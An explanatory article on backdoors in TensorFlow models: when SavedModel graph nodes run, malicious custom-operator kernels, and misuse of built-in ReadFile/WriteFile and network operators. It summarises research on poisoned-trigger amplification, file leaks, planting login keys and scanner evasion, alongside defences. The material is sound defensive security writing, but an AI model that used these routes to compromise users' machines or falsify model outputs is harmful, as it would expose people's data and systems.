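# Backdoors in TensorFlow graphs through custom operators and embedded nodes

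## What a saved TensorFlow model contains and when its parts run

TensorFlow is Google's open-source machine-learning framework. Programmers use it to train models, such as one that names the object in a photograph, and to run them on new data. A model often runs on a different machine from the one that trained it, so TensorFlow can save a trained model to disk in a format called SavedModel. Many users never train a model themselves and instead download a SavedModel that someone else has published and build it into their own software.

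A SavedModel contains learned numbers and a graph, the network of operations that TensorFlow executes to turn inputs into outputs. Most of these operations do arithmetic on tensors, which are arrays of numbers or text, but some read files, write files or change stored values. Whoever publishes a model can add extra operations to its graph, and TensorFlow will execute them along with the rest. Hidden behaviour of this sort is called a backdoor, and it may attack the computer that runs the model or only falsify the model's answers.

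### The folder on disk

TensorFlow's developer guide *Using the SavedModel format* shows that saving MobileNet, a small image classifier, produces a folder with two files, `saved_model.pb` and `fingerprint.pb`, and two subfolders, `variables` and `assets`.

The program is stored in `saved_model.pb`. The file uses Protocol Buffers, Google's binary encoding for structured records, so most of it is unreadable in a text editor. It contains a graph and some descriptive data, which TensorFlow's developers together call a meta graph. A file can hold several meta graphs, each under tags such as "serve" or "gpu", and the loader takes the one whose tags exactly match the caller's request. The format notes in TensorFlow's code repository list multiple meta graphs as a feature of the older 1.x versions, and few models use them now.

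The saved file contains no Python, although most people write their models in Python. The developer writes an ordinary function and marks it for conversion. TensorFlow then runs the function once with stand-in inputs and records every TensorFlow operation it calls, a process known as tracing. This recording is the graph, and TensorFlow saves the graph rather than the Python function. TensorFlow's *Introduction to graphs and tf.function* demonstrates this with a function that contains a Python print statement. Calling the function three times prints only one line, because the print statement runs during tracing and does not become part of the graph. Similarly, a Python command that deletes a file would run on the model builder's machine but not on the machine of someone who downloads the model. The downloaded graph contains calls to operators, which are the types of operation that TensorFlow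 can carry out in a graph.

Each graph works only for the kinds of input for which TensorFlow traced it. TensorFlow traces new graphs for new kinds of input, so one saved model can contain several, as TensorFlow's *A Tour of SavedModel Signatures* (2021) explains. A loaded model raises an error if it receives a kind of input for which it has no graph, because the saved model doesn't include the Python code needed to trace a new one.

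TensorFlow stores the traced functions in a part of the graph file called the function library, where one function can call another by name. The guide to graphs prints the graph of a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The top level has seven nodes, which are single entries in the graph. One node picks between two library functions, one for each branch, which together contain another ten nodes. Someone who inspects the model by listing only the top level can see that it branches, but not what either branch does.

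The `variables` folder stores the learned values as a checkpoint, the kind of file TensorFlow writes during training to save progress. MobileNet has 83 variables that training adjusts and 54 others, such as running averages. The `assets` folder holds outside files that the graph needs, typically a word list from which the model fills a vocabulary table. The `fingerprint.pb` file contains several 64-bit hashes that identify the model's contents. Matching fingerprints suggest that two copies are the same model, but they are no evidence that the model is harmless. The fingerprint is also in the same folder as the graph, so a person who changes the graph can replace the fingerprint too.

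A caller uses a saved model through signatures, its named entry points. Each signature links a name to a function and lists the function's inputs and outputs. In the MobileNet example, TensorFlow's command-line tool shows two signatures. The first, `serving_default`, takes images and returns 1,000 scores per image. The second, `__saved_model_init_op`, marks an operation that prepares the model for use. When the guide's Python code loads the same model and lists its signatures, only `serving_default` appears, so a Python user may never notice the other one.

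### Three nodes that compute y = 5x

A graph that multiplies a number by five needs three nodes, leaving aside some bookkeeping nodes that TensorFlow adds. Each node records four things:

| Name | Operator | Inputs | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Placeholder | none | type: 32-bit decimal number; shape: a single value |
| five | Const | none | type: 32-bit decimal number; value: 5 |
| y | Mul | x, five | type: 32-bit decimal number |

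`Placeholder` stands for a value that the caller will supply, `Const` for a fixed value and `Mul` for multiplication. The wiring of the graph consists entirely of the names in the third column: y comes after x and five because it lists them as inputs. If a caller supplies 3 for x, the node y yields 15. (In the function library x appears as a declared argument of the function and not as a node of its own, but the principle is the same.)

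A node names an operator but contains no machine code. TensorFlow looks that name up among the operators on the machine to find the kernel, the compiled code that performs the operation. Most kernels ship with TensorFlow, though some come from separately installed libraries. A node's record has no field for who added it or why, and a node that an attacker inserts has the same four parts as the nodes around it.

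The number 5 could also be stored outside the graph. The SavedModel guide uses a module that computes x times v, where v is a variable. The guide loads the model, sets v to 2, and retrains it for ten steps to output 10 for an input of 2, which raises v to 4.98. The model now computes approximately 5x, although only the stored value has changed and the graph is the same. Somebody could therefore tamper with a model through either the graph, which defines the computation, or the checkpoint, which supplies the variables' values.

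### From loading to the later calls

Loading starts when a program passes the folder's path to TensorFlow's load function. The Python loader's source code (TensorFlow, 2018) shows what happens next, though it comes from an older release and details may have changed.

The loader first reads `saved_model.pb` and makes every function in the library callable, without running any of them. It then recreates the model's variables as empty slots, its assets as file paths, and its resources, such as lookup tables, which stay in memory between calls. A function that uses a lookup table needs a reference to it, which the loader gets by running a saved function that creates the table. The developers note this in a code comment. Operators from the file can therefore execute before the model has its learned values.

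Next the loader fills the variables from the checkpoint. It then goes back through the resources and runs the initialisation function saved for each. For a vocabulary table, this function reads the word list from `assets` and enters the words into the table, so even a model with no backdoor may open files while it loads. When the load function returns, none of the model's prediction functions have run.

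TensorFlow's older graph mode is an exception. Operations in that mode wait until the program explicitly starts them, so the loader only puts the initialisation on a list for later.

TensorFlow uses a separate loader for models in the 1.x layout. According to its source code (TensorFlow, 2019), this loader restores the variables and then automatically runs the model's initialisation operation. TensorFlow's *Module* page for version 1.15 documents this behaviour, describing a "main op" that defines which operations run as part of loading. The developers also made sure that loading such a model and saving it again copies the initialisation operation into the new version, so re-saving a suspect model does not remove the operation, and it runs whenever someone loads the new copy.

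Before TensorFlow runs a function for the first time, it optimises the graph with a system called Grappler. Grappler calculates constant parts in advance, so a graph that adds 2 and 3 and then multiplies the sum by x becomes one that multiplies x by 5. It also merges duplicate calculations and can split independent parts between processors. The graph that runs can therefore differ from the graph on disk even if nobody has tampered with the model.

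When the program first calls a signature to get a prediction, TensorFlow picks the function whose input types match, prepares it as just described and runs its nodes. Later calls reuse the prepared graph. They can give different answers to the same input, because a model can keep state between calls. The example module in the SavedModel guide has a second function that overwrites the variable v. An input of 3 returns 3 at first but 6 after one call to that function, although the files on disk have not changed.

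TensorFlow does not run every node that it finds. Suppose the graph for y = 5x had a fourth node, z, that adds 1 to x, and no output used z. TensorFlow would skip it. The guide to graphs calls this non-strict execution: only operations that are necessary for the return value, or for certain documented side effects, run at all. Its example is a function that asks for the second element of a list with one element and then ignores the result. In a graph the faulty request causes no error, because TensorFlow never carries it out. (The guide expects an error when the same function runs as ordinary Python. Its own printed run shows none there either, probably because the graphics card's version of the operator does not check the position.)

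An operator with side effects, such as writing a log entry or updating a counter, may produce nothing that a later node uses. Many legitimate programs would break if TensorFlow dropped such operators for that reason. During tracing, TensorFlow therefore adds control dependencies for them, which are links between nodes that carry no data and only fix the order of execution. These links ensure that the operators run in the right order whether or not an output depends on them.

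In *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a model that writes a short text file and returns its input plus two. Running the model created the file even though the returned number does not depend on it. An attacker can therefore add this kind of operator without connecting it to the prediction, and the prediction can stay correct.

When a node runs depends on which entry point leads to it. The loader for 1.x models cuts each signature down to the nodes that signature's outputs depend on, and it cuts down the initialisation separately. A node can therefore be missing from every signature and still run each time someone loads the model.

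### Whether harmful operators act at loading or at inference

Two security companies differ on when malicious operators in a SavedModel take effect. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* warns that operators which read and write files can do damage when a user loads the model. Its threat classification form has a tick at "Model Load" and none at "Model Query". Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* classifies SavedModel files with suspicious operators as "runtime threats", which take effect when someone uses the model for inference (making predictions), and separates them from threats that act at loading.

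The function containing an operator determines when the operator runs. An operator in a prediction function runs when a program calls that function, not while the model loads. An operator in an initialisation function, or in a function that creates a resource, runs during loading. The same file can contain both kinds of operator.

Each company's page also contains support for the other's position. JFrog's two sample models have their file operators in the function that runs when a program calls the model, so loading alone would not run them, and Palo Alto Networks' description fits them better than JFrog's own. Palo Alto Networks advises against SavedModel because it contains code that executes when the model is loaded, which is true of initialisation functions but contradicts the company's own definition of the threat. HiddenLayer's experiments do not show whether loading alone is enough,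 since the researchers used a command that both loads and runs a model. None of the three demonstrates harm from loading alone. The evidence that it is possible comes from TensorFlow's source code and is quite solid, because the loader itself calls the initialisation functions.

To examine a suspect model safely, JFrog proposes a short script that loads the model with TensorFlow's normal load function and then searches the functions behind its signatures for file operators. But loading the model runs any harmful operations in its initialisation before the search begins, and the search does not cover the initialisation. It is safer to parse `saved_model.pb` as plain data, without loading it in TensorFlow, or to load the model on an isolated machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

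### The threat model and the two kinds of attack

In the basic scenario, someone publishes a model, a victim downloads and loads it, and the model's operations run with the rights of the victim's process. The publisher may have trained the model or altered and re-uploaded a well-known one. This requires no software bug. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) use much the same threat model, in which an attacker crafts a model file to execute code on the victim's system. They compared the storage formats of five widely used frameworks and concluded that SavedModel allows arbitrary code execution by design.

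The damage depends on the account that runs TensorFlow. HiddenLayer cites an earlier edition of TensorFlow's security policy, according to which a graph can read and write files, exchange data over the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. On a researcher's laptop, those permissions may include access to private keys and cloud passwords, while a prediction server running under a restricted account exposes less.

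Many people are at risk. Digregorio and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of Python developers in which 48% of respondents used TensorFlow. Google's exchange for TensorFlow models, TensorFlow Hub, moved to Kaggle in 2023, and Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation that Kaggle scans uploaded models for malware. SavedModel remains TensorFlow's native format for deployment, especially on systems without Python, although JFrog calls it a legacy format and Keras, the interface most people use to build TensorFlow models, now recommends its own format.

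TensorFlow's developers warn in their security policy that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". Anyone who loads an untrusted graph should therefore assume that the TensorFlow process can execute arbitrary code. The developers add that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models, and they recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. They also warn about checkpoints, even though these hold only values. If a program builds a file path from text stored in a checkpoint, an altered checkpoint can point the program at a different file.

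Under this position, a harmful model is not a flaw in TensorFlow. The developers do not count problems that arise only from running untrusted models as vulnerabilities, and they treat memory errors as security issues only where a benign production model can trigger them. Companies that run models for several customers on one server must isolate those customers from one another themselves. When HiddenLayer reported its file-writing models to Google, Google answered that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug and that users should run untrusted models in a sandbox. HiddenLayer's researchers replied that many people will not do so. Google has a point, because graphs that can write files are useful and TensorFlow cannot tell a wanted write from an unwanted one, but so does HiddenLayer, because advice in a policy document protects only the people who read and follow it.

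Pickle files, Python's format for saved objects, and Keras Lambda layers, which wrap an arbitrary Python function inside a model, both carry Python code. Unless a restricted loading mode blocks it, that code can do anything Python can when it runs. A SavedModel carries only calls to operators, so an attacker is limited to what the operators on the victim's machine can do.

Attackers who use a model have two kinds of goal, which require different defences. An attack on the host reads, changes or sends something on the machine that runs the model. To do that, the TensorFlow process has to make system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file or a network connection, for example. An administrator can record or refuse these requests, which is why a sandbox helps.

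An attack on the output changes only the model's predictions. A few extra nodes in the graph for y = 5x could make it return 4x for one particular input and the right answer for all others. Those nodes do arithmetic, like the rest of the model, and make no unusual requests to the operating system, so even the strictest sandbox would not prevent the wrong answer. Defenders have to examine the graph, check the answers against another source, or know who made the model and whether anyone has altered it since.

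An attacker can use a model's output to steal data from the host. HiddenLayer's researchers built an image classifier that reads a file on the machine and reveals its contents piece by piece through its predictions when it receives certain pictures. Although the data leaves through normal predictions, a sandbox that blocks the model's access to the file stops the attack.

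## Custom operators and the compiled code behind them

An attacker who controls only a SavedModel is limited to the operators on the victim's machine. TensorFlow users can write new operators in C++, as many legitimate projects do, for instance to split text into words. Each new operator depends on compiled code that runs inside the TensorFlow process but is stored outside the model.

### From registration to a loaded library

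TensorFlow's *Create an op* explains the procedure with a toy operator, ZeroOut, which takes an array of whole numbers and returns a copy with every number except the first set to zero. The developer first registers the operator's interface, which consists of its name and the names and types of its inputs and outputs. The example also registers a shape function, a short piece of C++ that computes the output's dimensions from the input's. This lets TensorFlow check whether the parts of a graph fit together without running them.

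The developer then writes the kernel, which reads the input and fills in the output each time TensorFlow runs a ZeroOut node. One operator can have several kernels, such as one for ordinary processors and one for graphics cards, and TensorFlow picks the one that matches the device and the type of data. A standard C++ compiler turns the registration and the kernels into a shared library, a file of machine code that a running program can load.

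A Python program loads the library with a single call. According to TensorFlow's *tf.load_op_library*, that call passes the file to the operating system's loading mechanism, which makes the new operators and kernels available in the TensorFlow process. TensorFlow rejects any operator whose name is already in use, so a library can't replace matrix multiplication by registering a second operator under the same name. This rule offers little protection, because the library's code is already in the process when TensorFlow rejects the name.

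### What the graph records

A node that calls ZeroOut has the same four parts as the nodes for y = 5x. One version of ZeroOut in TensorFlow's guide has a setting, `preserve_index`, for the position of the number to keep. A node that keeps the first number of an array x could look like this:

| Name | Operator | Inputs | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| first_only | ZeroOut | x | preserve_index: 0 |

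The loop that writes the zeros is in the library, and the node doesn't identify that library by file name, version or hash. If two machines have different libraries that both register ZeroOut, the same model can give different results on them. Someone can read all of `saved_model.pb` and find nothing wrong without learning what ZeroOut does. The hashes in `fingerprint.pb` cover the model but not the operator libraries.

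TensorFlow's developers advise projects to put a unique prefix on the names of their operators. `Addons>GatherTree`, for example, comes from TensorFlow Addons, a collection of extra operators. The prefix suggests where to look for the kernel but doesn't prove its origin, because another library could register the same name. TensorFlow's *tf.saved_model.SaveOptions* describes a list of permitted prefixes that a developer can set when saving a model. Without a list, TensorFlow permits all prefixes. This check runs on the publisher's machine, so it doesn't protect someone who downloads a model from a dishonest publisher.

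### When the library is missing

The machine that loads a model has to supply the kernels. In the forum thread *Load OpenNMT-tf saved model*, a user tried to load a harmless model trained with the OpenNMT translation toolkit and got an error that `Addons>GatherTree` was not registered, because the program had not loaded the library that contains this operator.

The error can also come later, so a server that starts normally may still lack a kernel. In a bug report that Lightrun republished, a user set up a text model on Triton, NVIDIA's software for running models on a server. The server started normally, and the missing operator, which splits text, caused an error only when the user requested a prediction. An unregistered operator isn't always a custom one. Newer versions of TensorFlow add built-in operators, and an older version reports the same error when a model uses one of them.

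A SavedModel alone cannot deliver a new kernel. An attacker could put a shared library in the model's `assets` folder, but TensorFlow's loader treats assets as file paths and does not load them as code. The victim's program would have to load the library explicitly, so a model that comes with a compiled library and instructions to load it deserves suspicion.

The attacker needs a second delivery route, such as a Python package, a server image (a ready-made copy of a server's software) or a phone app. Legitimate custom operators usually ship as Python packages. Ecosyste.ms' *TensorFlow Custom Op* lists a template, now archived, that TensorFlow's developers published in 2018 for distributing operators through pip, Python's package installer.

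A custom operator gives a victim a reason to install an attacker's package. Someone who sees an error about a missing operator will probably search for a package that provides it, and may not look closely at who published it. Once the package is installed, the attacker doesn't need the operator to take control, because a Python package can run code as soon as a program imports it. Code in the operator's kernel also runs each time the model calls the operator.

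### Palo Alto Networks' warning about unknown operators

Palo Alto Networks' scanner, Guardian, flags any SavedModel with an operator outside TensorFlow's standard set. The company says attackers can use unknown operators "to inject malicious code" that runs when a user loads the model.

A model refers to a custom operator only by name, and any malicious kernel is in a library. The attacker must therefore supply or alter the library as well. If the victim doesn't have the library, the model produces an error, and if the victim has a clean version, the operator runs harmless code. The library's code can also run before the program opens any model.

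The model alone is enough in one case, when a legitimate library on the victim's machine contains an operator that reads or writes files. An attacker's model can call that operator with inputs the attacker chose. As with the misuse of built-in operators, this needs no new code.

The warning is still useful, because an unknown operator name shows that the model depends on compiled code that a scan of the model file doesn't cover. The company also gives sound advice to review the code of custom operators, get them from trusted sources and audit the TensorFlow installation regularly. Palo Alto Networks' entry for LiteRT, TensorFlow's format for phones and small devices, repeats the explanation almost word for word and needs the same correction.

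### What a kernel can do once loaded

TensorFlow's security policy warns that an untrusted party who supplies kernels may be able to execute arbitrary code. A graph can only combine existing operators, but a kernel is native code that the processor executes directly. It runs with all the permissions of the TensorFlow process and can read that process's memory, which may hold other models or customers' data. TensorFlow doesn't restrict the kernel's system calls, so only isolation from outside the process can limit what it does.

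A kernel can also falsify the output. A malicious ZeroOut could give the right answer for every array except one that the attacker chose. The trigger could also be a date, the name of the machine or the number of earlier calls. The node would look the same in the graph as one that calls a correct kernel. Testing the model on a CPU would not test the GPU kernel, which may be separate code.

The library's code runs at several points besides the calculation. Loading a shared library runs its initialisation code. PyTorch's developers note this in their framework's source code, where the initialisation code registers custom operators. The same almost certainly applies to TensorFlow, because it also uses the operating system to load libraries and has the new operators available as soon as a library loads. The shape function can run when TensorFlow builds a graph, and the part of the kernel that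 reads a node's settings runs before the first calculation. Someone who installs a library just to inspect a model that needs it may therefore run hostile code before the model makes any predictions.

### Python callback nodes

TensorFlow also lets a graph call back into Python. When a developer wraps an ordinary Python function with `tf.py_function`, the graph gets a node that runs the function each time TensorFlow reaches that node. This is useful for debugging, for example, because developers can pause inside the function and inspect the values.

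These nodes call Python code from a model, but TensorFlow's *tf.py_function* states that the body of the function is not saved in the graph. The developers therefore advise against callback nodes in models that have to run elsewhere. They do not say why the body is left out, but another of their requirements explains it. The node must run in the same process, and so the same address space, as the Python program that created it. It only refers to a function in that program, so it cannot call the function once the model is on another machine.

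A downloaded callback node therefore lacks the code it needs to run, like a custom operator without its kernel. In another bug report on Lightrun, a user exported a text-detection model with a callback node and tried to run it on TensorFlow Serving, Google's software for running models on a server. The model failed to load because the operator for Python callbacks, `PyFunc`, was not registered.

An attacker can make a callback work by also supplying the Python program that creates the function, perhaps as the "example script" that comes with a model. The victim then runs the attacker's Python code directly, and TensorFlow's security policy treats such code like an untrusted kernel.

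### Custom operators on servers

According to TensorFlow's guide to serving, TensorFlow Serving includes operators when someone builds the server program. It doesn't load operator libraries while it runs. To add a custom operator, an administrator has to copy its source code into the server's source, add it to the list of supported operators and compile the server again. This requires the source code even if someone else wrote the operator.

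This applies to Google's own add-ons too. In *Issue using TF Text with Tensorflow serving*, Maxime (2019) asked why the official server image could not run an operator from TensorFlow Text, Google's text-processing library. Pedram Pejman replied that the server includes only TensorFlow's core operators, and pointed to the guide to building a server with custom operators.

Someone who can upload models to such a server therefore cannot add kernels to it. The person who builds the server image can, and many companies use images that others have built. A malicious operator's kernel runs only when a model calls the operator, but its initialisation code could run every time the server starts. So an image advertised as supporting many extra operators needs the same checks as an operator library.

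Once a malicious kernel is in use, an attacker may be able to trigger it from outside. TensorFlow's developers point out that the server has no authentication by default, so anyone who can reach it can run its models. An attacker could then send the trigger as an ordinary prediction request.

### Custom operators in LiteRT

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, supports only some of TensorFlow's operators, so a built-in operator in TensorFlow can be a custom one in LiteRT. TensorFlow's *Custom operators* demonstrates this with a small model that uses the arctangent function. The converter cannot translate the model into LiteRT's format until the developer allows custom operators. The converted file then fails to run, with the error "Encountered unresolved custom op: Atan", because the converter has copied the operator's name but has not produced a kernel for it.

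The app's developer has to write the kernel and register it explicitly. Google's *LiteRT Custom Op Dispatcher API* describes a simpler replacement for the older registration method, but the app still supplies the kernel. According to Google's *Supported Select TensorFlow operators*, if a model uses TensorFlow Text or SentencePiece, a library that splits text into pieces, the developer must build that library into the final app. An app that downloads a new model can therefore run only the custom operators it already has, so an attacker who wants to add a kernel has to compromise the app or a component its developers use.

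One security difference between LiteRT and TensorFlow is that LiteRT lets an app's developer replace the kernels of built-in operators, which TensorFlow's rule about names is meant to prevent. A familiar operator name in a LiteRT model therefore doesn't guarantee that Google's code will run.

The second difference is that a custom kernel can act while the model loads, before any prediction. When LiteRT loads a model, it calls each custom operator's initialisation function, if it has one, once for every node that uses the operator, and passes in that node's settings from the model file. Even a benign kernel has to handle these settings safely, since they come from whoever made the model.

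### (A)iSpy: malicious code in the runtime

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker can do with a malicious add-on to the software that trains and runs models. They worked mainly with ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models in the ONNX format. Their add-on registers as a graph optimiser, which rewrites a graph before the runtime executes it, as Grappler does in TensorFlow. In their scenario, a developer installs the add-on from a public package index, expecting it to speed up models.

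The first attack strengthens a backdoor that an accomplice plants in the training data. The researchers trained image classifiers on three standard image collections and measured how often a trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer. With a single poisoned picture in the CIFAR-10 collection, a simple trigger worked 0.3% of the time without the add-on and 97.2% of the time with it. The paper's introduction reports a rate above 97% for all three collections, but the detailed results are lower for two of them, including ImageNet at about 92 to 93%.

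The second attack steals the settings a company used to train a language model, such as the learning rate. Finding these settings can take weeks of computing. The add-on hides them in the trained model's weights or in its answers to certain questions. The researchers recovered the settings without error for all 19 combinations of model and dataset. The add-on opened no network connections, because the stolen information left with the model.

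Rahaman and colleagues ran most of these experiments as separate scripts to isolate the effects. They then built the add-on into ONNX Runtime and report that the attacks still worked there, and that the strengthened backdoor reduced accuracy on normal pictures by less than 2%.

Five malware tools (ClamAV, LOKI, CAPA, Malcat and YARA) did not flag the compiled add-on. The researchers explain that the public rules for these tools do not cover this kind of malicious code, so the result is unsurprising, and better rules might detect the add-on. Netron, which draws a model's graph, showed nothing suspicious either. This is also weak evidence that the add-on is hard to detect, because Netron only displays the graph and users must judge for themselves whether it looks suspicious.

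A drawing of the graph is hard to judge because the runtime merges and rearranges operations before executing them, and the result depends on the software versions, optimisation level and hardware. There is no public record of what the final graph should look like, so an inspector has nothing to compare it with.

The study didn't test TensorFlow, and its success rates may not apply there. Rahaman and colleagues stress that access differs between frameworks. ONNX Runtime's training software lets an add-on read and change values throughout training, while an add-on to NVIDIA's TensorRT receives only the inputs of its own operator. A TensorFlow kernel is closer to the TensorRT case, since it receives only its node's inputs and settings. Native code can still look for other data in the same process, so this limit isn't a security barrier, but reaching that data would take more work and depend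 more on the version of TensorFlow.

In TensorFlow too, checking the model file cannot find harmful code in a library, and checking the library against lists of known malware may miss it. Code that avoids files and network connections also leaves little for a system monitor to detect. One advantage for TensorFlow users is that a model's graph has to name any custom operator it depends on, whereas (A)iSpy needs no mention in the model file.

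### Checking an operator library

The first step is to read the library's source code. A reviewer has to cover the kernels for every device, the shape functions, the initialisation code and any Python code in the package, since each can run. An operator that only does arithmetic doesn't need to open files or connections, so calls that do this stand out. A falsified calculation is much harder to spot. If the publisher won't release the source, the user has to trust the publisher or isolate the process.

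The source is useful only if the compiled library comes from it. The simplest way to ensure this is to compile the library oneself. The alternative is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so several people can confirm that the published file matches. TensorFlow 2.8 and earlier use an older convention for compiled C++ code than later versions, so one project may need several library files, each needing its own check.

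The user can then pin the library's hash, which means recording it and having the installer refuse any file whose hash differs. This stops an attacker who later takes over the project from substituting a new version, but it doesn't help if the first version was already malicious. Rahaman and colleagues make the same point about signatures and reproducible builds, which establish where a package came from but not what it does to the data.

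It may also be possible to remove the library altogether. TensorFlow's developers recommend trying to build an operation from existing operators before writing a new one. ZeroOut, for example, needs only a multiplication by an array with a one in the first position and zeros elsewhere. Their more realistic example is median pooling, which replaces each region of an image with its median value. Two built-in operators may be enough, one to cut out the regions and one to sort their values, although a custom kernel could be faster and use less memory. Anyone who rewrites an operator this way should compare the old and new versions on many inputs, on an isolated machine because the old library still has to run. Small differences may come from rounding, but a large difference on a few inputs could come from a bug or a backdoor trigger.

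## Built-in operators that reach files and the network

TensorFlow's standard installation includes operators that read files, write files and open network connections, so a model can do all of these without a custom operator. These operators have ordinary uses, and most models that contain them are harmless, but an attacker can use the same operators with different inputs.

### What the operators are for

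Since a saved graph contains no Python, a model that has to open a file while it runs needs an operator to do it.

Many of these operators handle input data. Training datasets are often too large for memory, so TensorFlow reads each piece from disk while the processor works on the previous one. One operator reads files of equal-length records. Another lists all files whose names match a pattern, which is useful when a dataset spans thousands of files. A third fills a lookup table from a text file, such as a list of words and their numbers.

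The saved graph usually also contains operators that read and write checkpoints. A harmless SavedModel therefore often contains operators that read and write files, even if its prediction functions never use them.

Other built-in operators let developers see what happens inside a running graph. A printing operator sends messages to the screen or a log, and can append them to a file instead. A debugging operator passes a value on unchanged and sends a copy to a monitoring tool, which may be on another computer.

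TensorFlow has network operators mainly to support distributed training, in which many machines have to exchange values and call functions on one another. The server program that TensorFlow includes for such jobs accepts connections from anywhere and executes the graphs it receives without checking them, so TensorFlow's developers say it is for internal communication only. This design makes sense if the same organisation writes the graphs and owns the machines.

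The two plainest file operators are ReadFile and WriteFile. ReadFile takes a path and returns the contents of the file. WriteFile takes a path and some contents, and writes them to that file, replacing what was there. Many harmless models use ReadFile to fetch their input from a path that the caller supplies, as JFrog points out. A photo classifier could begin like this:

| Name | Operator | Inputs | Settings |
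|---|---|---|---|
| path | Placeholder | none | type: text; shape: a single value |
| photo | ReadFile | path | none |
| pixels | DecodeJpeg | photo | colour channels: 3 |

The caller supplies the path, ReadFile fetches the file and DecodeJpeg turns it into pixels. If `path` were a Const node, the model's publisher would have chosen the file, which could be anywhere on the machine and might not be a photo. The ReadFile node would be the same in both models, so an inspector has to look at the node that feeds it. A model with a word list also opens a file its publisher chose, normally one in the model's own `assets` folder, so a fixed path doesn't prove bad intent.

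### Kernels that the victim already has

An attacker only needs to add nodes to the graph, with their inputs and settings, to misuse a built-in operator. The compiled code that opens files is Google's, and the victim installed it with TensorFlow.

The attacker therefore avoids the obstacles of using a custom operator. The victim gets no error about a missing operator and doesn't have to install a package. An audit of the TensorFlow installation would find only official files, and a search of the model folder for compiled programs would find nothing. TensorFlow Serving doesn't load operator libraries while it runs, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the server already includes the core operators. The same graph can also work on different processors and operating systems because each installation has its own kernels, provided that the files the graph uses exist there.

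Palo Alto Networks warns that a user may never learn of the attack, because the predictions can stay correct. Possible traces include a file that changed at the time of a prediction, and a TensorFlow process that read a private key or contacted an unfamiliar address. A changed file remains on disk, but reads and connections leave evidence only if someone was recording them.

HiddenLayer's researchers showed that an attacker doesn't need to know in advance where the target files are. They published a sample model that searches a disk for web pages of a certain type and replaces them with a page that accepts remote commands. They also suggested that a graph might be able to wipe a disk, or encrypt files for ransom using TensorFlow's own arithmetic.

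Protect AI's *PAIT TF 301*, an entry in the security company's list of model threats, warns that ReadFile can help steal passwords by sending file contents to a malicious server. But ReadFile only brings the contents into the graph, so the model needs another way to get them to the attacker. A network operator can do this, but a model without one can still leak data through its predictions if the attacker can see them, as with HiddenLayer's image classifier.

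### How a file write leads to code execution

In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (DL stands for deep learning), Nabeel and Starov (2025) of Palo Alto Networks found no operator that would directly run a program of their choice. An attacker can get the same result by having the model write or change a file that other software on the machine later runs as part of its normal work.

A computer runs many files without asking its user. Command shells run a startup file when the user opens a new session, web servers execute the code inside certain pages, and Python programs load their libraries from disk each time they start. HiddenLayer's researchers mention TensorFlow's Python files as a possible target. If an attacker altered these files, the victim would run the attacker's code the next time they started TensorFlow, even with a different model.

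An attacker can gain access to a machine by changing certain files, without running any new code. JFrog's example is the file that lists the keys accepted for logging in to a user's account. If a model adds the attacker's key to this file, the attacker can log in as that user, provided that the machine accepts remote logins. Protect AI also warns that a model could overwrite other models or training data, which would spread the damage to systems that never loaded the original model.

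The TensorFlow process must have permission to change the file, and some program must later use it. Both are likely on a personal laptop, where the user who runs TensorFlow often owns the startup files and installed Python packages.

The attack is harder to trace because the TensorFlow process only writes a file, and the harmful code runs later in a different process that may have nothing to do with machine learning. An investigator who examines that process may not connect it with a model that someone ran the week before. Deleting the model doesn't undo the file change, so anyone who finds an unexplained WriteFile node in a model they have already run should also check which files it changed.

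### TensorAbuse

HiddenLayer's samples rely on operators whose names describe what they do. The TensorAbuse attack uses less obvious abilities of TensorFlow's operators. Zhu, Chen and colleagues presented it in *My model is malware to you* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025.

Zhu and colleagues started their search from TensorFlow's APIs, the functions that programmers call when they write a model. Many of the thousands of APIs are useless for an attack through a saved model, because their effects end when the Python program does. The researchers therefore developed a technique to identify persistent APIs, which remain part of a model after saving, and found 1,083 of them in TensorFlow 2.15.0.

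Zhu and colleagues then used large language models to analyse these APIs and classify their capabilities, because the documentation mainly describes what an API is for, and a person would need a long time to study more than a thousand of them. They identified five main capabilities, and give file access and network messaging as examples of what an attacker can exploit.

The figure of 1,083 counts all the functions that can become part of a saved model, not just dangerous ones, and much of what TensorFlow models do is arithmetic. The researchers exploited 20 of these APIs, or just under 2%. An attacker may be able to use others, since 20 is only the number the researchers needed for their demonstrations.

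From these 20 APIs they built five attack primitives, which are small building blocks for larger attacks, and then four complete attacks:

- a file leak, which gives the attacker the contents of files on the victim's machine;
- IP exposure, which reveals the machine's network address and so may show which organisation is using the model;
- arbitrary code execution, which runs code that the attacker chose;
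- shell access, which gives the attacker a command line on the machine.

The researchers made all four themselves, so the study shows what is possible but not how often criminals do it.

Language models make mistakes when they read source code, so some of the capability labels are probably wrong. These errors have little effect on the main claim, because the researchers used the 20 APIs in actual attacks. They are a bigger problem for defenders who want a complete list of risky operators, because a scanner based on the labels would miss any operator the model wrongly classified as harmless. Nabeel and Starov, who later searched TensorFlow 2.18.0 in a similar way, checked their examples by hand.

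Two other groups have since tested the four attacks on their own systems. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) and *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) each describe a tool that monitors running models, and both tools detected all four attacks. This is good independent evidence that the attacks work, because the tools respond to what a model does to the machine rather than to the names of its operators.

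### The scanner results and what happened next

Zhu and colleagues tested their four attacks against Hugging Face (the most widely used site for sharing models), TensorFlow Hub, and Protect AI's model scanner, ModelScan. None of the three detected any of the attacks.

ModelScan examines SavedModel files, but according to Ali and Case, it looks for operators on a predefined list of unsafe ones. An attack that uses only operators missing from that list can pass the check even if the scanner works as intended.

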